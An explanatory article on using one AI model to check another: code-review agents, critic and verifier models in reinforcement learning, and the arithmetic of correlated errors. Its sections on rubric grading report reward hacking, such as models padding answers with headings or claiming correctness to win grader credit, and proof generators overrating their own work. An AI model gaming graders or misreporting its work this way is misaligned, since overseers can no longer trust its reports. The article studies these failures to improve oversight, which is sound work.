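# Cross-checking between AI models in development practice, and how it fails

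## What it means for one model to check another

AI developers now routinely cross-check models, using one to find errors in the work of another. The second model may review the first model's code, grade its answers, or solve the same problem separately so that someone can compare the results. Developers do this mostly because models already write more code than people can read closely. Cross-checking assumes that the second model will notice what the first one got wrong, even though both may have learned from much the same text.

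The code-hosting site GitHub provides a simple example. Its coding agent, Copilot CLI, plans and writes changes to a program and can ask a second agent, Rubber Duck, to critique its work. GitHub tested the pair on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of hard coding problems from open-source projects, using a Claude model from Anthropic for the coding agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the reviewer. One task concerned the search function of Open Library, an online book catalogue. The new code contained a loop that should have added four filter categories to each search, but it stored them all under the same key, so each one overwrote the last and three of the four disappeared from every query. The program threw no error, but the reviewer found the bug by reading the code, as GitHub reported when it introduced the tool. Since May 2026, sessions that use a GPT model have also had a Claude reviewer, according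 to GitHub (2026).

The reviewer points out errors but changes no files, and the main agent decides what to do with the criticism, as GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* explains. Review can happen again when the change becomes a pull request, a proposal that others examine before someone merges it into the main copy of the program. Traditionally, a person approves the pull request. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, off by default, to count a model's approval toward the number a project requires. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a tool in which models comment on the pull request but a human still approves it.

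GPT-5.4 may have found the bug that the Claude model missed because a different company trained it and it has different blind spots. It may also be better at finding this sort of bug. Or perhaps any second review would have found it, since looking for faults in a finished loop is easier than writing the loop in the middle of a long task. We can't tell from this case which explanation is right, and much of the evidence on cross-checking has the same problem.

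### Three forms of cross-checking

In review, one model (the checker) criticises, grades or verifies the output of another (the author). The checker may return comments, a score, or a yes or no. Because it reads the author's work, it can point to the exact line that is wrong, but a confident, mistaken explanation in that work can also mislead it.

A developer can instead have several models do the same task without seeing one another's work, and then compare the results. If the task has one right answer, any disagreement means that at least one model is wrong, and no model has to judge another's reasoning. However, this method requires doing the whole task several times, and agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement, as the arithmetic below shows.

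Some products mix the two. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a subscription tier in which eight AI agents each review the same change and the product combines their separate findings. Keeping every finding will catch the most bugs but pass on every agent's false alarms, while keeping only findings that several agents report will reduce false alarms but lose any bug that only one agent spotted. The eight agents' opinions also may not be independent. Researchers measure this with an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters who would provide as much information.

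The remaining form of cross-checking compares designs rather than outputs. A developer builds two kinds of network, gives them the same task and scores them the same way. One might be a transformer, the design behind most current language models, which relates each word to all the words before it. The other might be a state-space model, which reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary of fixed size. If only one of them fails on some kind of item, the developer suspects its design. If both fail on the same items, the cause is more likely something they share, such as the training data or a faulty test question. This method tests conclusions about models and will not usually catch a bug in a particular piece of code.

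### What "different" can mean

A checker can differ from the author model in several easily confused ways, including family and architecture. A model family is one developer's line of models, such as Claude or GPT, and its members usually share training data and methods. Architecture is the design of the network, regardless of its training data or developer. Many families share an architecture because most developers build transformers. Switching to another company's model therefore changes much of the training but may change little of the design.

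Product names don't reliably show which company or underlying model is involved. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, sort reviews by whether the same product wrote and reviewed the code, but they warn that divisions between products may not match those between companies or models. For example, Jules and Gemini Code Assist count as two products, though Google operates both. The Open Library case is the reverse, since a single product, Copilot, included models from two developers.

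These distinctions matter because models make both random and systematic mistakes. A random mistake is one that a model might not repeat if it did the task again. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so a second run of the same model may catch such a mistake. A systematic mistake recurs, for example because the model has learned a wrong fact or a bad habit, or consistently misreads a certain kind of instruction. The model will probably make the error when it writes and overlook it when it reviews. GitHub says it uses a reviewer from another model family because a model that reviews its own work still has the blind spots that came from its training.

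A checker from a different model family may still fail on the same problems as the model it checks. Developers train on overlapping text, so a misconception that is common on the web can reach all of their models. Some problems are also hard for every model, so failures cluster on them even when the models have no particular error in common.

### Precision and recall

A checker's performance can be measured by its precision, the share of its findings that are right, and its recall, the share of the real errors that it finds. Suppose a change contains ten bugs, and a checker leaves eight comments, six of which point to different real bugs. Its precision is six out of eight, or 75%, and its recall is six out of ten, or 60%.

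The two pull against each other. A checker with instructions to mention anything suspicious will find more bugs and raise more false alarms, while one that speaks only when it is nearly certain will do the reverse. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an account of OpenAI's code reviewer, put the choice in terms of what a comment is worth to the person who reads it:

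P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In a hypothetical case where catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another twenty, a comment is worth making if it has at least about a 31% chance of being right. A comment about a typo that would waste two minutes of someone's time isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct, because checking it takes longer. OpenAI's team chose to give up some recall for precision, reasoning that people stop using a noisy reviewer.

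Recall is harder to measure than precision. A person can go through a checker's comments and decide which are right, but measuring recall requires a list of all the errors, including those nobody has noticed, and no such list exists for newly written code. Researchers usually use bugs that they planted or that people had already found. Trębacz and colleagues used bugs that had already been found, and they point out that they cannot determine from such a test whether anything new the checker reports is correct.

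### The arithmetic of false agreement

Recall also depends on whose errors the checker is looking for. To see why, take two models that each judge a list of claims, and consider only the claims that are in fact false. Let p1 be the share of these that the first model accepts, and p2 the share that the second accepts. A false agreement occurs when both accept the same false claim, so that nothing is flagged. Its rate, in the notation of Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, is

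FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

where ρ is the error correlation. It measures how much more often the two models fail on the same items than they would if their failures were independent, and independence corresponds to 0.

The first term is the overlap that chance would produce. The second is the extra overlap from the models' tendency to fail on the same items. The formula is the definition of correlation, rearranged. If each model scores 1 for a false claim it accepts and 0 for one it rejects, the two square roots are the standard deviations of those scores. Multiplying them by the correlation gives the covariance, which for yes-or-no events is the rate at which both happen minus the rate that chance predicts.

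Whatever the correlation, the two error rates set limits:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p1, p2)

Two models can share at most as many errors as the better one makes. They may share none, unless their error rates add up to more than 100%, in which case they must share some.

If the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%, then out of 1,000 false claims, the first accepts 100 and the second 50. The table shows what happens as their errors become more alike.

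| Error correlation | False agreement | Of the first model's 100 errors, the second rejects | Of the second model's 50 errors, the first rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 0.5% | 95 | 45 |
| 0.3 | about 2.5% | about 75 | about 25 |
| about 0.69 (the maximum at these rates) | 5% | 50 | 0 |

The correlation cannot reach 1 here because one model makes twice as many errors as the other, so the two sets of errors can't match exactly. Within the possible range of correlations, false agreement varies tenfold without any change in either model's accuracy.

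The third column shows the second model's recall when it checks the first. Recall falls from 95% to 50% even though the second model is no worse than before, so recall measured on one author model's errors may not hold for another's. In the last column, the weaker model checks the stronger one. At a correlation of 0.3 it still exposes about half of the stronger model's errors, which is useful, but at the maximum correlation it exposes none.

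The formula describes models that judge the same fixed claims separately, but in review the checker reads the author's output, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated in that setting. The formula also leaves out false alarms. A checker that rejected everything would have a false-agreement rate of zero and would be useless, so a low rate indicates a good checker only if its precision is also decent.

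### Accuracy, difference and agreement

A checker can therefore reduce false agreement by being more accurate, which lowers p2, or by failing on different items, which lowers ρ. In the middle row of the table, false agreement is about 2.5%. Halving the checker's error rate to 2.5% while the correlation stays at 0.3 reduces false agreement to about 1.7%. Halving the correlation to 0.15 while the error rate stays at 5% reduces it to about 1.5%. An improvement in one can be offset by a loss in the other. A checker with a correlation of only 0.1 that accepts 15% of false claims leaves false agreement at about 2.6%, slightly worse than the more accurate but more correlated checker in the middle row. If a checker errs on exactly the same claims as the author model, the correlation is 1 and the false-agreement rate equals the author model's error rate, the same as with no checker.

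In one incident at Anthropic, the benefit of using a different checker seems to have come from its greater accuracy. In March 2026 the company changed its coding tool, Claude Code, to clear old reasoning from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug made the tool keep clearing reasoning at every later turn, so the model repeatedly lost the record of why it was taking its current actions. The change had passed several human and automated reviews as well as the usual tests. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code with access to all the relevant repositories. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not. Both models belong to the same family, so the difference did not come from another developer's perspective. One bug is weak evidence, and Anthropic's remedy was to give its reviewer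 access to more repositories, which suggests that a checker's accuracy depends on what it can access as well as on which model it is.

Measuring how much it helps to use a different model as the checker would require comparing two equally accurate checkers, one from the author model's family and one from outside it. Without that comparison, a success like the one at Open Library could be due to either the checker's accuracy or its difference from the author.

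Counting how often two models agree does not show how well one checks the other, because the record looks the same whether both are right or both are wrong. The agreement rate can even rise as the checking gets worse. Suppose two models check 1,000 claims, 800 true and 200 false, and for simplicity both accept all the true ones. With the error rates from the table, independent models would disagree on 28 claims and jointly accept one false claim. At a correlation of 0.3, they would disagree on about 20 and jointly accept about five false claims. At the maximum correlation, they would disagree on only 10 and jointly accept 10 false claims. Agreement rises from 97.2% to 99% across these cases, and someone who could see only the verdicts would probably trust the last pair most. Telling the pairs apart requires an answer key or an outside check, meaning a test, such as running the code, whose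 result does not depend on a model's judgement.

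## Critic models used in training

GitHub's Rubber Duck reviews the work of a model that has already been trained. Developers also use critic models while training the author model. A critic's mistakes matter more at that stage because the author model can learn to repeat a bug that the critic overlooks.

Most of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. In each round, the author model writes several answers to the same prompt. A critic, a checker used in training, reads each answer and returns a critique or a score. If it returns a critique, a person reads it and rates the answers. People can't rate every answer the training needs, so the developer then trains a reward model, a network that predicts people's ratings. If the critic returns a score, the developer can use it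 directly as the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the author model to favour the answers with higher rewards.

Several of the laboratories discussed below use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer i receives the reward R_i, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then the answer's advantage is

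A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Adding the same bonus to every answer in the group therefore changes nothing. A critic does damage when it gives undeserved credit to only some answers, because the author model then learns to do whatever earned the credit.

### Constitutional AI

In an early version of this loop, the author model criticised itself. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers, using 16 principles they had written instead of human labels of harmfulness. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The model criticised each answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, then rewrote it. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for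 example, it first recommended an app, then criticised this as an invasion of privacy, and finally advised against the idea. The researchers ran four rounds of criticism and revision on each prompt and trained a new model to imitate the revised answers.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt and another model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices and human judgements of helpfulness trained a reward model for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the final models less harmful than models trained on human labels. The comparison probably favoured the new method somewhat, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained a refusal, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasive answers.

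Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked only for a revision, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. Much of the gain in this stage may therefore have come from a second attempt with clear instructions, regardless of the critique's content.

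Too much reinforcement learning also made the models overly harsh, or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. Rewording the principles, using all 16 of them to produce the labels, and making the labels less confident all helped, though the researchers judged some of these improvements only by reading the output. Anthropic still uses a later version of the method. It says Claude now uses a much longer constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses.

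### CriticGPT

OpenAI tried using a critic to help the people who rate answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer and comments on specific passages of the answer. Training required code with known errors, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in review. They could also test the bugs on a critic, and were told to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

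The same contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could quickly tell whether a critique had found it. Their ratings trained a reward model, and reinforcement learning against it produced CriticGPT. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

For comparison, McAleese and colleagues had contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers write their own critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs a model had made by itself. The human reviewers tended to write fewer comments, and some didn't know the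 software libraries involved. The researchers had no doubt that some people could do better.

The inserted bugs are an easy test in one respect, because people made them and CriticGPT had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. It might well make the same natural errors as ChatGPT, which started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model during training). The test on natural errors doesn't settle whether CriticGPT would miss these shared errors, because it used only errors that a person had already caught.

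CriticGPT was a better critic than ChatGPT, although both came from the same model family and OpenAI used less computing power for CriticGPT's later training. Its advantage seems to have come from being trained to criticize. By a rough extrapolation, a larger model without that training would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to miss as few inserted bugs.

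Most developers would probably use such a critic alongside a person, so the researchers also gave reviewers CriticGPT's comments as a first draft. The reviewers often deleted comments and less often added any. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented or trivial problems. Compared with critiques by people working alone, they were more thorough but contained more of these problems. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people who had help from CriticGPT outperformed those who didn't 60% of the time.

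The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include the real bug, and also to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. They generated 28 candidate critiques of each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length weight × number of highlighted passages

A larger weight favours longer critiques. Human reviewers working with CriticGPT achieved a better balance than the critic alone did at any setting. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best author model, since finding out would have required collecting ratings and training again for each one.

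OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The difference overstates the critic's effect on any given answer, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but it does show that the critic could pick out answers worth rechecking. OpenAI did not test the last step of the loop, which is training an author model with the improved ratings.

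### A verifier for the verifier

Mathematical proofs are a harder case for a critic than short programs, because a proof can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language and another to grade them. The grader, which they call a verifier, lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. For training, mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward depended on how close it came to their score s:

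R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

It also had to use the required format, or it received nothing.

This reward gives full marks to a verifier that correctly scores a bad proof 0, even if the faults it lists are invented. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier was rewarded for predicting those grades. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that a correct score with invented faults no longer earned full marks. The meta-verifier's average grade for the quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, an independent grader might have found a smaller improvement, because the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from the meta-verifier.

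The author model, or proof generator, received its reward from the finished verifier. At first it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. Shao and colleagues responded by making it write an assessment of each proof and rewarding both parts:

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment × meta-verifier's grade of it)

When the verifier scores a proof 0, the author model still receives a reward of 0.24 if its self-assessment gives the same score and explains the faults properly, but it receives nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. For a proof scored 0.5, an accurate self-assessment brings the total reward to 0.62, while rating the proof as perfect brings it to at most 0.50. A correct proof with a correct self-assessment receives 1, so the author model gets the highest reward by finding and fixing its mistakes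 before it finishes.

As the author model improved, it made subtler mistakes, and the verifier needed new examples to keep up. DeepSeek labelled these automatically. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. DeepSeek sent unclear cases to mathematicians or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement. However, if the verifier never noticed a flaw, the proof would receive a perfect score, and the next verifier would learn to accept that flaw.

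In the final tests, one model both wrote and checked the proofs, refining its best attempts until one passed all 64 checks or it reached the limit on rounds. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. A critic from the same model family can help a great deal, at least when its developer has trained it on human judgements and has enough compute to run it many times.

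A proof can pass every check and still be wrong. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model largely with DeepSeek's rewards, but dropped the part for self-assessment. They combined it with two other versions of the same model, and the system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 olympiad, one above the gold medal threshold. In a separate test, each of the three versions gave the same proof full marks eight times, even though the proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument and its conclusion had an explicit counterexample.

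Their tests also suggest that versions within a family can differ considerably. The strictest version, judging alone, accepted 4.5% of the wrong proofs in a sample of 300. When the team also required eight unanimous approvals from a second version with different training, this fell to 1.1%, because the second version rejected six of the eight wrong proofs that the first had accepted. Requiring eight more approvals from the standard version instead removed only two, so the number of judgements doesn't explain the difference. Adding the second version also raised the share of correct proofs rejected from 69% to 81%. In these tests, a jury of three models from other developers decided which proofs were correct. At the olympiad, where people did the grading, both that jury and NVIDIA's own verifiers estimated a score of about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. On the two problems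 the system did not solve, both sets of models gave its proofs credit that the human graders refused.

### Model graders and rubrics

Many tasks have neither a proof to check nor a test to run. For these, developers often give a model a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and use its grade as the reward. A medical rubric might ask whether an answer names the likely diagnosis and whether it tells the patient when to seek help. If s_k is 1 when the grader decides that the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

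R = Σ w_k·s_k / Σ w_k

DeepSeek trained *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) with graders of this sort on tasks that are hard to verify, in place of the older kind of reward model, which outputs a single number. The model that writes the answers also grades them, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its grading. DeepSeek describes the scores as highly robust and says the method needs few human labels. But a model that grades itself will probably credit some of its own systematic errors, and it may also prefer answers that resemble its own.

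To train *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA built a grader on another developer's model, one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It used human preferences to train the grader to follow written principles, then used the grader throughout reinforcement learning. For software tasks, the reward came from running tests instead. *GLM-5* (2026) combined three kinds of reward: fixed rules, reward models that output a number, and language-model graders. Fixed rules are precise but cover little. Reward models are more consistent than language-model graders but easier to exploit.

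### Learning what the critic misses

To exploit a grader is to raise its score without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses a critic's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls. This doesn't require intent on the author model's part. Some answers get high scores from the critic for a bad reason, and the training algorithm makes them more common.

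A made-up example shows why a critic's accuracy at the start of training is a poor guide to its accuracy later. Suppose an author model makes 100 errors on a set of tasks and the critic catches 90. Training then removes 80 of those 90. If nothing else changes, 20 errors remain and the critic catches ten of them. Its recall has dropped from 90% to 50%, although the author model makes far fewer errors than before. Now suppose training also rewarded the ten errors the critic missed, and they grew to 120. The author model would then make 130 errors, more than when it started, and the critic would still report only ten.

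In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how this develops. They trained Qwen models on medical and scientific questions, using a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, to supply the reward. Every 20 steps, the same grader and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers to questions from a separate benchmark. With the eight-billion-parameter model, both graders' scores for the medical answers rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger grader's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

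The stronger grader can also be wrong, but a constant bias in either grader could not make the two curves move in opposite directions. A bias that changed with the answers could, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

To fix this, the team left out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no trick would work every time. The table gives the stronger grader's average score for the eight-billion-parameter model between steps 400 and 600.

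| Reward used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped at random | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% dropped at random | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| More weight on criteria that best separate the answers | 27.0% | – |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the scientific questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak when the team dropped half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. In the medical runs, dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none. Removing similar criteria together helped more, because otherwise a near-copy of a missing criterion could still reward the same trick. Changing the weights backfired, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria that the author model was learning to game. The team could not have detected the decline from the reward on the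 training questions, since the medical runs with the full rubric and with dropped criteria all scored about 98%.

Another remedy is a better critic. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same Qwen model with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as its grader. At each stage, they measured the share of each grader's newly credited criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With the weaker grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both graders came from OpenAI and neither belonged to the Qwen family, so the improvement probably came from greater accuracy rather than a difference in developer. The two graders made the same kinds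 of mistake in similar proportions, such as crediting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

Developers can also stop training when the damage starts, if they can detect it. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires no second grader. They had the author model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rose as the model learned to meet the criteria without seeing them. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weaker grader's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

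Stricter grading instructions can close particular loopholes. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that gained credit by claiming their answers were correct. Scores fell when the researchers told the grader to ignore such claims and quote the text that satisfied each content criterion. In one run, all eight answers to a prompt had received full marks 41% of the time. The rubric score gives GRPO no training signal in such a group, because every answer has the same score.

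None of these remedies helps if the rubric leaves something out, because a more accurate critic would still grade against the same rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with the stronger grader, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78% when judging without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% went to avoiding faults or being correct.

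## Code review by a model of the same family

### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses the same underlying model to write code changes and to review them. OpenAI also has verifiers that score Codex's code during training, but it trained reviewing as a separate task instead of shipping one of them as the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues explain that a training verifier should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises some false alarms. It also has extra information about each task, so it doesn't have to guess what the code is meant to do. A reviewer in daily use has to favour precision over recall, and it often has only an incomplete description of the task.

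Most earlier automated reviewers saw only the diff, the lines a change adds and removes. This is quick, but a change can look correct and still break code in another file. OpenAI found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. Training the model specifically to review code improved its reviews further. Experienced engineers graded the comments, though Trębacz said in a talk that they found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Trębacz had sometimes needed an hour to discover that a comment that looked wrong was right, even when the code was Trębacz's own.

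On GitHub, the reviewer posts only problems in its two highest priority levels, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. It also follows review instructions that a team puts in a file called AGENTS.md. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives the example of an internal notification that another OpenAI product relies on. Renaming the notification looks harmless and the code still compiles, but the other product would stop receiving it. In a test that included known violations of such rules, the reviewer reported 98% of the required findings when it had the rules, compared with 58.3% for the baseline. The baseline probably missed many of the findings because it lacked knowledge of the project, which a model from another developer would also have lacked.

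Srikanth describes the model as an additional reviewer and says a project's tests and required approvals still control the merge. Some projects require very little, however. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built a product without writing any code by hand. Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents, and revises until they all approve. Human review is optional, and the agents often merge the pull requests themselves. The team merged about 1,500 in five months. Codex also runs the application and checks how it behaves, which may catch bugs that every agent missed when reading the code.

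### What OpenAI's figures show about shared errors

A model that reviews its own code may miss the same bugs it missed when writing it. Training might even teach it to write code in ways that the reviewer won't fault. OpenAI can't measure this directly, so it compares the reviewer's results on code written by Codex and code written by people. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer has so far remained similarly effective, but acknowledge that the two sets of pull requests differ.

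The 46% and 53% measure precision only roughly, because a developer may ignore a correct comment about something minor or accept a doubtful one to be safe. They are weak evidence about shared errors, since a bug that both the author and the reviewer overlook produces no comment. Such bugs could lower the 36%, but so could better code, and OpenAI gives no matching figure for human-written pull requests.

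Another of OpenAI's tests comes closer to measuring recall. The team took problems that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then counted how many the current reviewer found with different limits on its thinking. Even with a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. But it found fewer of the known problems in Codex's code than in people's, and its recall there fell faster as the limit tightened.

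This pattern would appear if the reviewer shared the author's blind spots, but also if the author model had already removed the easy bugs from its own code and left the hard ones. The second explanation fits somewhat better with the finding that extra thinking narrowed the gap, because a model with a mistaken belief would probably keep it however long it thought. The test can't measure the worst shared errors, those that the whole model family overlooks, because an earlier OpenAI reviewer had found every bug in it.

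Bugs found after a merge would be better evidence, because finding them doesn't depend on the reviewer noticing them. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged changes now need a later fix, but they give no numbers, and better code from the author model could have had the same effect.

### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic's tool divides the work among several agents, which read the change in the context of the whole repository. According to the tool's documentation, *Code Review*, each agent looks for a different kind of problem. A further step checks each suspected bug against how the code actually behaves, to remove false alarms. The tool then merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity, and posts them next to the relevant lines.

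This verification step probably consists of more reading, since Redwerk's *Claude Code Review*, a blog post by a company that sells Claude Code automation, says that the tool doesn't execute the code. If so, and if the same model both finds and verifies bugs, a mistaken belief about how a software library works could cause the agents to miss a bug or the verification step to throw out a correct finding.

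The review never blocks a merge by itself, but a team can set up its own system to block one when the tool reports a serious bug. Anthropic's training course *AI in the PR review loop* suggests that people focus on whether the change does what the plan intended and whether its risk is acceptable.

When Anthropic launched the tool in March 2026, it reported that 54% of its pull requests received substantive review comments, up from 16%. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The tool found problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5, and in 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines, with an average of 0.5.

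None of these figures measures missed bugs. Suppose the tool reviews 100 pull requests and leaves one correct comment on each of 54. If the pull requests contained 60 bugs, it found 90% of them, and if they contained 540, it found 10%. Anthropic's two headline figures would be the same in both cases. Neither figure would have counted the Claude Code bug that got past the company's automated review that same month as an error. The under-1% figure may also make the tool look more precise than it is, because an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it incorrect.

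InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* quoted a user who objected that having Claude both write and review the code did not meet even a minimum safety standard. In Anthropic's best example, the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it on their own. But Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude or a person wrote that line, so the example doesn't resolve the objection.

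### Self-correction without feedback

The objection has some support from research on self-correction, in which a model reconsiders its own answer without new information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer, and then answer again. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Earlier studies reported gains on the same tests, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model could not change an answer that was already right.

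A model can be good at repairing mistakes and still lower its score. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows why with a simple identity. If A is the share of answers that are right at first, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A)·r − A·h

If a model repairs 40% of its wrong answers and spoils 4% of its right ones, revision adds 18 percentage points when it starts at 50% accuracy. When it starts at 95%, revision lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, because there are many more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. The two effects cancel at a starting accuracy of A = r / (r + h), about 91% here, where r is the share of wrong answers repaired and h is the share of right answers spoiled. A better author model therefore needs a checker that spoils a smaller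 share of right answers, even if the share of wrong answers it repairs stays the same.

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, school maths and causal reasoning. Asking them to revise their answers lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. On the maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 wrong answers and made 44 right ones wrong, a gain of 25.5 percentage points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started with 1,220 of 1,319 right, corrected 27 answers and made 31 wrong, although a tight limit on its reasoning makes this a poor guide to its normal performance. In a separate test on the reading questions, wording that pushed the models harder to change their answers increased new errors more than corrections.

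Other recent results are more encouraging. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models and found that self-correction improved their pooled results on every benchmark. The gains were most consistent on a kind of logic puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. On these puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. That share reached 13.25% on the reasoning and expert-knowledge questions. The strongest model, Gemini Pro, usually gained less than the others, perhaps because it had less room to improve or had already checked its work while reasoning. The study did not test code.

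Some of the reported gains and losses may have nothing to do with finding mistakes. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) attributes most of the apparent effect in models of up to 12 billion parameters to the format of the answer. For example, a second attempt can raise a score just by putting the same answer where the grading program can read it.

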